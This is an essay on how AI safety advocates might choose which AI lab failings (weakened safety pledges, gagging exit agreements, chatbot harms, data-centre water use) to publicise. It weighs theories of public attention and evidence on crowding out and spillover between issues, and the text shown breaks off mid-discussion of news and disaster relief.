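# How AI safety advocates should choose which lab failings to bring to public attention

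## What advocates have to choose between

A few companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year, grades the safety practices of those three and six others: Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China.

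Among other things, critics accuse AI labs of racing to build systems nobody will be able to control, breaking safety promises, gagging departing staff, releasing chatbots that harm children, and using too much water in their data centres. A group that wants labs to behave better has to choose which of these to publicise, because it has few staff and the journalists, voters and legislators it hopes to reach have limited attention. A campaign about water might use up attention that a warning about loss of control needed, or it might win an audience that later listens to the warning. Advocates need evidence to tell which is likely and under what conditions, and the answer could differ between campaigns.

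### Who the advocates are

A safety advocate here means a person or group that campaigns publicly to reduce severe risks from AI. The groups are young and do not get along especially well. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as a network of local groups. It calls for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, and mostly holds small protests outside labs' offices. Stop AI, founded a year later, uses civil disobedience, such as blocking OpenAI's doors. PauseAI says the two groups split because PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal action. ControlAI briefs politicians and pays for advertising, which in 2023 included a blimp over an international summit on AI safety, but it does not organise demonstrations.

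Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending on the 2026 US midterm elections by AI-focused super PACs, committees that may spend without limit as long as they act independently of candidates. Committees that favour more regulation spent $44.4 million of that. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the largest safety-minded network. An advocate who takes that money has an obvious conflict of interest when deciding which of Anthropic's failings to publicise.

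### Four groups of failings

Some lab conduct bears directly on the risk of catastrophe. In March 2026 a group named Stop the AI Race rallied at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, then marched to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism quoted one organiser, Michaël Trazzi, as saying that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could lead to human extinction, and that the heads of the labs call the risk real. This complaint is about the labs' main work, so it would apply even to a lab that kept every promise and treated its staff well.

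Broken or weakened safety promises form another group. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because the danger thresholds had proved hard to judge, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying, more bluntly, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

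"Weakened" describes this case accurately because Anthropic rewrote the promise openly, before the hardest parts fell due, instead of quietly missing a deadline. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) fairly cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

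Advocates can also draw attention to secrecy and the treatment of staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces both Piper's account and the reply of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that the exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling former employees' equity and that OpenAI had never used it. Within days, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

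The last group is ordinary harms to users, workers or neighbours, which resemble the harms other industries cause. Some are severe for the people who suffer them. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, note that the suits follow a consumer-protection template from an earlier case against Meta. Neighbours complain mostly about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In November 2026 voters went against the industry in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Gage lists.

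These groups sort failings by the kind of conduct involved without ranking them, and a single failing can belong to more than one group. OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case. Shortly after the row over them, current and former lab employees published a letter warning about the race to build human-level AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific charges thin and pointed to a possible reason in the letter itself, that agreements with the companies barred the signatories from saying more. If that is right, an apparently minor matter of employment law was keeping the public from hearing about a much larger one. But the signatories may also have had little more to tell, and the letter alone does not show which explanation is correct.

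### Secondary by whose ranking

An advocate's higher-stakes issue is the one they think would do the most harm if neglected. For most safety advocates, this is loss of human control over AI or catastrophic misuse of it. A secondary failing is a lab practice that the same advocate thinks is wrong but much less important, so advocates can differ on which failings are secondary.

Other critics of the labs have different priorities. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for labs to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers who also work on AI's harms to society. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, these researchers argued that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected damage the industry was already doing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute,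 a research group, similarly says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from present technology, including everyday chatbot errors.

Khlaaf ranks chatbot errors as the neglected issue and extinction warnings as the distraction. Public attention works the same way under either ranking, so both camps can use most of the evidence about it. But they cannot use that evidence to determine which ranking is correct, because that depends on how likely and how bad the various harms are.

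### Terms for what happens to attention

Agenda-setting is how coverage and campaigning determine which issues people and governments think are important. It is different from changing people's opinions about an issue, since a voter can have a firm view on AI that never affects how they vote.

Salience is how important an issue seems to people at a given time, compared with other issues. It can be low even when most people share an opinion on the issue. According to Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, most Americans, Europeans and Australians already believe that AI is moving too fast to be safe, but few consider the subject very important. On this account, advocates gain little by persuading more people that AI is risky, and need instead to persuade people to give the issue higher priority.

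Crowding out occurs when a gain in attention, concern or effort for one issue causes a loss for another. For example, a newspaper's only technology reporter might spend a week on data-centre water use and drop a planned article about loss of control. Spillover occurs when a gain for one issue causes a gain for another. For example, the reporter could make contacts inside a lab while writing about exit contracts, and one of them could later pass on a story about skipped safety tests.

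The word "caused" matters in both definitions. Public interest in a problem tends to fade whatever else is happening, a pattern Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle. Concern about extinction could therefore fall while concern about water rises, without either affecting the other. A single event, such as an election or a war, could also reduce both. To show crowding out, a researcher has to estimate how much attention the losing issue would have had if the other had never risen.

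Opportunity cost is what a campaign's time and money would have achieved if spent on another issue. It arises even if no one else's attention shifts. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, in sixteen months about three full-time UK policy advisers got 125 politicians to sign a statement recognising extinction risk from AI. That is roughly four adviser-years of work, or about 31 signatures per adviser-year. If one adviser had spent a year on data-centre water instead, a first guess at the opportunity cost would be 31 signatures.

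This figure is only a first guess. The most sympathetic politicians probably signed early, so stopping a year sooner would have lost fewer than 31 signatures. The figure also leaves out the team's other results, including two debates in the House of Lords. And some effort takes almost nothing away from other work. If a resident who would otherwise have stayed out of AI politics joins a campaign to stop a data centre next door, a campaign about extinction loses nothing.

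### Five places where crowding out could occur

The term "limited attention" covers several different shortages, because attention to an AI issue passes through at least five places, each with its own limit.

| Place | What crowding out would look like there | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News space | Articles on the secondary failing replace articles on the higher-stakes issue | Counts of coverage in news archives over time |
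| The concern of audiences | People who come to worry more about the secondary failing worry less about the higher-stakes issue | Experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen groups; surveys that return to the same people |
| Policymakers' time | Hearings, questions and bills on one displace those on the other | Legislative records; interviews with officials and their staff |
| Advocates' own staff and money | An organisation moves people or funds from one to the other | Budgets, staffing records and histories of campaigns |
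| The lab's effort to improve | The lab repairs the publicised failing with people or computing power taken from graver safety work | Companies' conduct before and after publicity, set against similar companies that escaped it |

Editors do not allocate news space (pages, airtime and reporters' hours) according to how serious a subject is. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The accusation was not new, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it spread so widely when so many earlier warnings had not. Advocates can also pay to reach the public without going through editors. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) checked, ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid an established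 creator to make with it drew 1.6 million.

Advocates need separate evidence that an audience cares about an issue, because people can see coverage of it without becoming concerned. One person may watch an entire video on extinction and feel little, while another may read one paragraph about a chatbot and a teenager and think about it for months.

How much time policymakers give an issue depends partly on how much the public cares about it. PauseAI's appeal for support, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she could not act without public backing. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it is one politician's remark, relayed by an organisation that wants to supply that backing. But it shows how a lawmaker can agree with advocates and still give their issue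 no time.

Accounts differ on which resources advocates lack. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field, and PauseAI puts its total spending power since 2023 at $600,000. Leicht, in *The Flood*, says that in Washington plenty of money is on its way, but only a handful of advocacy organisations can use it. Both could be true of different parts of the movement. A new donor can relieve a shortage of money much faster than a shortage of experienced lobbyists.

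The lab's effort is the hardest of the five to observe from outside. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, its term for readiness to control far more powerful systems. This gap cannot show that disclosure crowded out the harder work, because grades from a single date would look the same whether or not disclosure had taken researchers away from other work. Publishing documents is also far easier than working out how to control such systems, and D+ was the highest mark any lab received for existential safety.

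An effect in one of these places is weak evidence about the others. Two articles on labs may compete for the same page while both make the reader more worried about AI. Readers may take on a new worry even in a year when a legislature has time for only one AI bill. A lab might move its safety researchers onto a problem in the news without any newspaper, voter or legislator noticing.

A story can reduce coverage of catastrophe in the short term and increase it later. While reporters were covering OpenAI's exit agreements, they presumably passed over other stories, some of which may have concerned catastrophe. But the coverage also helped free former employees to speak, and what they know could lead to stories about catastrophe for years. An archive search limited to that month would miss those later stories and find only the drop in coverage.

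Comparisons of size often cause confusion here. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, so the two numbers are not really comparable, though data centres plausibly do mobilise people more readily. Neither number is evidence of crowding out, because nothing in the comparison suggests that any of the Pennsylvania signatories would otherwise have campaigned about extinction.

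## Theories of how public attention is won, shared and lost

Theorists disagree about how much of a decline in public interest in a problem comes from other problems crowding it out and how much from people getting tired of it.

### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that American alarm about a domestic problem mostly does not track how bad the problem is. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints his account of five stages, which he thought almost always come in this order:

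1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, something dramatic, such as the riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public notice. People assume that the country can fix the problem fairly soon.
3. People then realise what a solution would cost. Part of the cost is that the arrangements behind the problem benefit someone, often millions of people. Cars cause smog, and drivers like their cars.
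4. Interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and some are bored. By now another issue is usually entering its own second stage, and it has the advantage of being new.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in limbo, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the government created during the excitement usually survive.

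In Downs's theory, the rival issue arrives only in the fourth stage, when people are already losing interest. Crowding out is therefore one of several causes of the decline, and Downs did not say how much of it crowding out explains.

Concern about climate change in the United States roughly followed this course. According to Guber and Bosso (2012), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, the issue seemed to have won wide public attention in 2007, the year Al Gore shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his work on it. By March 2010 only 28 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming, down from 41 per cent three years earlier. A recession and a fight over health care dominated politics in between and probably contributed to the decline. But Guber and Bosso also cite research in which people who knew more about global warming felt less able to affect it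 and cared less, which sounds like the discouragement in Downs's fourth stage. The poll trend doesn't show how much of the decline came from rival issues and how much from discouragement.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three features. A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found him unclear about how many problems he meant the cycle to cover, though their own test on US federal agencies supports his claim that activity stays higher after the peak than before it.

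Data-centre water use fits these conditions well. The neighbours suffer while many more people use the AI, so Downs's theory predicts that national interest will fade even if the neighbours stay angry. OpenAI's exit agreements fit poorly because the remedy was quick and easy, and required no sacrifice from the public that could have worn down its interest.

Loss of control does not fit the theory neatly, because it would harm everyone but has not yet harmed anyone, whereas Downs wrote about problems that were already hurting people. The third stage should still apply strongly, because slowing AI development would cost the labs a great deal and deny users products they want.

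An advocate can therefore use a short burst of attention to win an easy fix, but should use a burst about loss of control to create something that outlasts the attention. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government set up during the War on Poverty and which was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue. He also noticed that parts of an old problem can become attached to whichever problem dominates next. This form of spillover gives advocates a reason to stay ready to raise a faded issue again.

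### Why villains might help

Downs expected public attention to the environment to fade more slowly than attention to most issues. Even Power Line, a conservative blog that uses his theory to predict the death of environmentalism, acknowledges this. Part of his reasoning follows from his three conditions. Smog is visible and reaches most people in a city, and technology can remove some pollution without making the majority give up much.

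He also thought it helped that the public could blame a few villains. Gabrielle Simonpoli explains in a student guide on the London School of Economics' website that people can press the fossil fuel industry to change without antagonising most of society, but that acting against racism, which has no small group of culprits, would require people to change their own behaviour.

Downs's forecast held up reasonably well at first. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reports Harris polls in which the share of Americans who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in 1976. The environmental writer Donella Meadows thought the press had stayed excited about the environment for almost a decade after the first Earth Day in 1970. By January 1996, however, Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* reported that only 12 per cent of Americans listed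 air and water pollution among their top concerns, compared with 47 per cent for crime. The two polls asked different questions, so the fall from 66 to 12 exaggerates the decline, and none of these figures isolates the effect of having someone to blame.

AI labs make good villains in Downs's sense, since they are few, rich and run by well-known people. This should help every campaign against them, including one about the race itself. But a villain can also narrow what the public asks for. *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) describes how the story of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill became one about making BP clean up and compensate residents of the Gulf coast. US energy policy did not change, and within a year the government was allowing deepwater drilling again.

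The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023) goes further and argues that blaming oil companies distracts people from the real work. The AI equivalent would be a lab that apologises for gagging its staff, cancels the contracts and carries on racing.

### Public arenas

Downs treated the public as a single audience moving from subject to subject. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described problems competing for attention in separate arenas, including the news media. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at once.

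Some of these capacities are small. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) noted that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of The New York Times usually carried seven or eight. These limits produce a steep hierarchy. According to a summary by Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become famous, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them in public view, and most stay at the margins.

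A problem also needs fresh drama to stay near the top of the public agenda. Loss of control is hard to keep there because the warning is much the same every month, but a lawsuit about a teenager and a chatbot gives reporters a filing, then testimony, then perhaps a verdict.

Sheldon Ungar, who extended the model, found that scientists' claims about global warming drew little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of summer 1988. He concluded that environmental claims do best when they are tied to dramatic real events. Advocates can prepare material before such an event, though they cannot choose when it happens. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have been such an event in the autumn 2026 surge of attention to AI risk.

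In this model, spillover is most likely through the links between arenas. A newspaper investigation can prompt a hearing, the hearing gives reporters something new to write about, and attention to the problem grows in both places. On this view, the failing most likely to win attention is one that a court, a legislature and a newsroom can each take up, which may not be the most serious one. Having separate arenas also limits how much problems crowd each other out. A town's vote on a data centre takes no time from a House of Lords debate about extinction.

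Hilgartner and Bosk also distinguished concern about problems that affect a person directly from "surplus compassion", the concern left over for everything else. Zhu points out that people tend to care less about international problems when the economy is doing badly. Failings that readers can connect with their own lives, such as those of a chatbot their children use, therefore have an advantage. Loss of control would affect everyone, so it should count as a direct concern too, but people who do not feel threatened will presumably treat it as somebody else's problem.

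Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, thought theories of cycles and theories of competition were compatible, because competition drives changes in attention and the stages of a cycle describe those changes. Downs gave competition a smaller role, since he thought people could get bored or discouraged even when no other issue competed for their attention.

### Attention as a zero-sum game

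Zhu held the strongest form of the competitive view, arguing that an issue can join the public agenda only at the expense of others. New television channels and magazines do not make room for more issues, because the audience still has 24 hours in a day and a limited capacity to process information. Even in surveys that let people name as many important issues as they liked, respondents named no more than four or five on average.

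Zhu's model follows the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem. With a single rival issue, it can be written as:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of people naming the issue, ΔP is its change from one week to the next, and Q is the share naming the rival. M and N are the numbers of news stories about the issue and the rival. The values on the right-hand side come from the week before, and b and c measure how strongly coverage moves people. M × Q represents recruitment, in which coverage of the issue wins over people who had been worried about the rival. N × P represents defection, in which coverage of the rival draws people away from the issue. The equation has no term for people who were worried about neither, so in this model issues can only take followers from each other. A negative b would contradict the theory, because it would mean coverage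 of an issue sent people to its rival.

Zhu tested the model on the three issues that Americans most often named between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. The test compared 16 national polls with 48 weeks of coverage on the front page of The New York Times and on three networks' evening news.

The deficit and the war did take public concern from each other. Around the federal government shutdown of October 1990, news about the deficit shifted people's concern from the war to the deficit. War news shifted concern the other way after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again when the allied build-up made fighting look imminent. But news about either issue increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters often speculating about harm to the economy when they covered the deficit or the war.

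Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive and concluded that competition is the norm, but two of those four, in which recession news appeared to draw people away from the deficit and the war, were not statistically significant. Of the four significant effects, two showed competition and two showed the opposite.

The data are also thin. With only 16 polls for 48 weeks, Zhu had to estimate most of the weekly opinion figures by drawing lines between polls. The three issues made up only about 40 per cent of the answers, and the test ignored movement to or from the other answers. The polls also measured how people ranked the issues, and a voter can move the deficit from first place to second without worrying about it any less. The results are therefore not good evidence for the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people who worry more about one threat worry less about others.

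Advocates can probably learn most from the recession result. Coverage of one issue seems to have helped another because reporters explained how one could lead to the other. If this also holds for labs, a story about exit contracts would help the warning about loss of control when it explains that the contracts stop staff from describing dangers. A story that treats the contracts as an employment dispute would not help the warning, and might take followers away from it.

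Zhu accepted that there are exceptions, and cited a study in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent of coverage of the others or reinforced it. Those subjects are closely related, as the failings of AI labs are. Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, still described it as unsettled whether public issues mainly compete or cooperate.

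### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) examined how a single issue gains public attention. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein argued that this can reinforce itself. When people repeat a claim, it comes to mind more easily and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

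Two motives keep such a cascade going. People who know little about a subject take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, which is often reasonable. People also endorse what looks like the dominant view to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call someone who tries to start a cascade an "availability entrepreneur", a term that could include a safety advocate with good press contacts.

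Their main examples are scares they consider costly mistakes: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the apple chemical Alar, and the crash of TWA Flight 800. They accept that such campaigns can also do good by overcoming public apathy and starting debate on long-neglected problems.

If Kuran and Sunstein are right, how far a claim spreads depends only loosely on how serious it is. A minor failing with a memorable example could easily spread further than a grave one without an example. They also describe local cascades, which may be confined to a core of activists. Advocates whose colleagues talk only about extinction could easily overestimate how far the subject has spread.

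The theory does not specify which belief a cascade would strengthen. After a month of stories about OpenAI's exit agreements, readers might remember only that OpenAI gagged its staff, or they might come to distrust AI labs in general. General distrust would make a warning about loss of control more believable, but remembering one company's agreements probably would not.

### Worries as complements

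The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that worrying about one problem does much to reduce worry about others. In the Astral Codex Ten post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, he replies to readers who had defended an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu. They took the argument to be that the public has limited interest in AI, so the more of it goes to superintelligence, the less is left for unemployment or autonomous weapons.

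Alexander tries the same reasoning on other subjects. It would sound bizarre to tell people to stop worrying about police brutality and worry instead about police who fake evidence. Hearing about faked evidence makes people readier to believe that the police abuse their power, so each complaint helps the other. In economic terms, the two worries are complements, meaning that more of one increases demand for the other, rather than substitutes, where more of one reduces it.

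Alexander thinks that unrelated worries, such as obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants, are neither substitutes nor complements. They compete for newspaper columns only in the trivial way that vineyards and space programmes compete for land and labour. He suggests sarcastically that near-term and long-term AI risk must be the only two substitutes in the entire intellectual universe.

The police example is persuasive, but it has two features that other pairs of complaints may lack. Both complaints accuse the same institution, and similar remedies, such as independent investigators, could help with both. Complaints about labs usually accuse the same institution but only sometimes have similar remedies. An outside auditor might catch both a skipped safety test and a broken promise, but wouldn't address water use unless someone added it to the audit.

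Alexander's other examples support him less than he thinks. They show that certain arguments sound odd, but an argument can sound odd because it is rude. He himself suggests that supporters of different causes may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other. That would discourage these arguments whether or not attention to one cause reduces attention to another. Zhu's results suggest that it sometimes does, since concern moved between the deficit and the Gulf War, which look about as unrelated as Congress and COVID. These arguments are also less rare than Alexander claims. The Breakthrough Institute makes one of much the same form when it complains that blaming oil companies distracts from the real work.

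One of his own earlier essays also fits his argument awkwardly. Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) describes how people stopped talking about the environmental causes of the 1990s, although conditions had become neither noticeably better nor worse. Climate change became much more prominent over part of the same period, so the older causes should have gained attention if related worries were always complements. But the episode does not show that the worries were substitutes either, because Downs's theory explains the silence by boredom rather than competition.

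Alexander has a stronger case about money. He points out that funding for long-term AI risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund. He argues that if the fund stopped supporting AI work, it would probably pay for work on nuclear war or pandemics, and unemployment would get nothing. An advocate should therefore ask where the money would otherwise have gone. Within a single campaign group, it would usually have gone to another of the group's own campaigns, so there the higher-stakes issue and a secondary failing do compete for the same money.

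### One slot or a bigger story

These theories lead to two conflicting predictions about AI labs. If Zhu is right and the public treats trouble at AI companies as one issue, the failings compete for a single place on the agenda of editors, readers and legislators. Related failings would compete most, because an editor who has just run one story about a lab's misconduct will not want another. If Alexander is right, each failing makes the whole industry more newsworthy. Newspapers assign reporters to it, readers learn the companies' names, and the next story needs less explanation.

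Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles a month about AI labs, four of them on loss of control, and then a scandal breaks about exit contracts. If the newspaper has a fixed amount of space for AI labs, the total stays near ten and articles on loss of control might fall to two. If the scandal makes the labs more newsworthy, the total might rise to eighteen, with five on loss of control. The share of articles on loss of control would fall from 40 per cent to 28 per cent even though the number rose. A researcher who looked only at shares would wrongly conclude that the scandal had crowded out coverage of loss of control.

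The single-slot prediction could hold at first and the bigger-story prediction later, because a newspaper can hire a second AI reporter within a year but not within a week. An advocate who needs legislators' attention for a vote next month should therefore worry more about the single slot than one building public support over several years.

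## What news archives and organisational records show

Archives and official records let researchers follow an issue for decades, long enough to see what happened after the public lost interest. They are better at showing that two issues rose or fell together than at showing why.

### What remains after attention fades

To test Downs's claim about what follows a peak, Peters and Hogwood used the official handbook of the US federal government to record 2,071 changes to federal bodies between March 1933 and July 1982. A change meant that a body was created, abolished or replaced by another. For each policy area, such as defence or welfare, they found the decade with the most changes and compared the periods before and after it.

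In the five areas compared, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This suggests that activity on an issue does not fall back to its earlier level when the issue drops out of the news. By then the issue has an agency, whose staff want to keep their jobs and whose clients may have a legal right to be consulted.

The 66 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. The decades in the tables differ in length, because the 1930s figures cover less than seven years and the 1970s figures run to mid-1982. Peters and Hogwood also included education, which by their own count peaked in the 1970s and so has no later decade to compare, and left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. If we replace education with housing and divide the changes by the number of years, defence, international affairs and welfare had more activity after the peak, while transport and housing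 had less. The Cold War probably explains much of the rise in defence and international affairs.

Counting changes is also an odd way to measure the lasting effects of a burst of attention. Abolishing an agency adds to the count, but an agency doing its job for thirty years does not. Public works had 16 changes in the 1930s, one in the 1960s and none after that. The government may have lost interest, or the surviving bodies may have needed no changes.

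The data provide decent evidence that an issue leaves something behind after it fades, but little evidence of how much. They also can't show whether this holds for the environment, the issue Downs wrote about, because environmental changes were still at their peak when the data ended.

The timing of organisational changes may be more useful to advocates. Peters and Hogwood compared their counts of changes to federal bodies with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, the changes peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four they peaked in the decade after. A campaign may therefore still get a new agency after its issue has slipped down the polls.

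Government spending seems to follow public concern less closely. Yao, Liu and Stephens (2019), in *Exploring the Dynamics in the Environmental Discourse*, compared polls with federal environmental spending from 1965 to 2007. They used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another, and found that public opinion had little influence on spending. Presidents' attention to the environment helped to predict the public's, but not the reverse. With only one spending figure a year, the test can easily miss a modest effect. Still, the finding adds to the case for using a burst of attention to win something lasting, such as a new body or a legal duty.

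Arguments can also outlast a burst of attention. Ylä-Anttila, Vesa and colleagues (2018), in *Up with ecology, down with economy?*, read 1,274 newspaper articles from the United States, Finland, France, Russia and India, all published around UN climate conferences between 1997 and 2013. Among the claims by politicians and government agencies that gave a reason for or against climate action, the share with an ecological reason rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Among businesses it rose from 5 to 25 per cent, though businesses made only 11 ecological claims in the whole period. Ylä-Anttila and colleagues conclude that attention to ecology rises and falls around an upward trend. Their sample cannot establish that trend, because climate was bound to be in the news in the weeks around a conference. But it suggests that established politicians gradually took up an argument that had come mostly from campaigners.

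### Fifty years of Swedish television

Swedish television news offers a long test of the single-slot prediction. Between 1961 and 2010, when coverage of one environmental problem surged on the public broadcaster's main news programme, coverage of the others usually grew too. There was no sign that intense interest in one pushed the rest out.

This is the best archival evidence for the bigger-story view, because it covers every environmental story on one programme for half a century. There is little similar evidence. Lyytimäki (2015) noted in *Prospects for environmental communication* that most such research follows a single environmental issue, and that comparisons of several are hard to find.

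A single outside event may have increased coverage of all the issues, so the correlation does not prove that coverage of one caused coverage of the others. A leak at a chemical plant gives reporters a reason to write about rivers, factory waste and food safety in the same week. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Spirals of Attention. Environmental Journalism in the Swedish News Media*, parties, voters and the media all put the environment at the top of their agendas in the 1988 Swedish election. An election like that would increase coverage of every environmental subject, whether or not coverage of one led to coverage of another.

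An event that increases coverage of two subjects can hide the fact that one is crowding out the other. Suppose a lab's new model would by itself prompt six extra articles on chatbot harms and six on loss of control, but every three extra articles on chatbot harms displace one on loss of control. Coverage of loss of control then rises by four articles instead of six. Anyone counting articles would see coverage of both subjects rise and might conclude that they help each other, even though the articles on chatbot harms displaced two on loss of control.

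Newsrooms are another possible shared cause. In the 1990s Swedish editors cut environmental journalism heavily, at about the time that coverage and public interest declined. When an editor appoints an environment correspondent or abolishes the post, every environmental issue is affected. An appointment counts as spillover if coverage of one issue prompted it. For example, if a surge of stories about acid rain persuaded an editor to hire someone who later wrote about pesticides, the acid rain stories helped bring attention to pesticides. It isn't spillover if the editor was following a general fashion for the environment.

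Experiments such as those by Hoes and Gilardi avoid the problem for individual readers, because the researchers randomly choose which message each reader sees. Researchers who study whole news systems can't randomly assign oil spills or elections to countries, so they have to look for events that come close to random assignment.

### Wars, recessions and a pandemic

Environmental issues may gain coverage together and still lose it to other news. *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021) cites the Swedish media scholar Monika Djerf-Pierre, who studied thirty years of television news and found that economic news and news of armed conflict crowd out environmental news during crises. Together with the fifty-year record, this suggests that environmental campaigners risked losing more coverage to a war or a recession than to one another.

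British coverage looks similar. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* describes research that found press coverage of climate change fell more than fivefold between 2007 and 2012, while coverage of terrorism stayed fairly high. Richard Thomas compared the late-evening weekday news on the BBC and ITV in 2007 and 2014, and found that the economy received much more attention in 2014, while environmental issues had almost disappeared. But 2007 was a peak year for climate coverage, so boredom could explain part of the fall, as with the American polls.

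*How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* deals with this better by estimating how much climate coverage there would have been without the pandemic. It uses just over a million articles published by 34 Swiss news outlets between April 2019 and October 2020. The estimate is a statistical projection based on the months up to the end of January 2020. Actual coverage after that was 46 per cent below the projection, or about 60 fewer articles a day. Climate posts by Swiss Twitter users were 55 per cent below the projection for them.

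The drop is so large that some of it must be due to crowding out, but 46 per cent is probably too high an estimate. The earlier months included the height of the school climate strikes and Greta Thunberg's visits to Switzerland. Projecting from those months assumes that the excitement would have lasted, which Downs would have doubted. The pandemic left less room for climate news, but it also kept protesters at home, so reporters had fewer climate events to cover.

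Some climate activists tried to link their issue to COVID-19, with little success. In 2020, 11 per cent of Swiss tweets about climate change mentioned COVID-19, but only 0.5 per cent of tweets about COVID-19 mentioned climate change. An AI safety advocate who links loss of control to the top news story should expect a similar result. The advocate's existing followers will see the link, but most people following the main story will not.

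### How competing news changes government decisions

On one day in May 1999, a storm in India killed a reported 278 people and a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. A similar storm had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks reported it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

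Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a pattern, using about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They compared disasters that happened during the Olympic Games with those that happened at other times. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would have been misleading, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid. The timing of the Games is unrelated to how badly disaster victims need help, so lower need could not explain any drop in relief during them.

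They also measured how busy the news was each day by the number of minutes a typical network newscast spent on its top three stories. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the figure was sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

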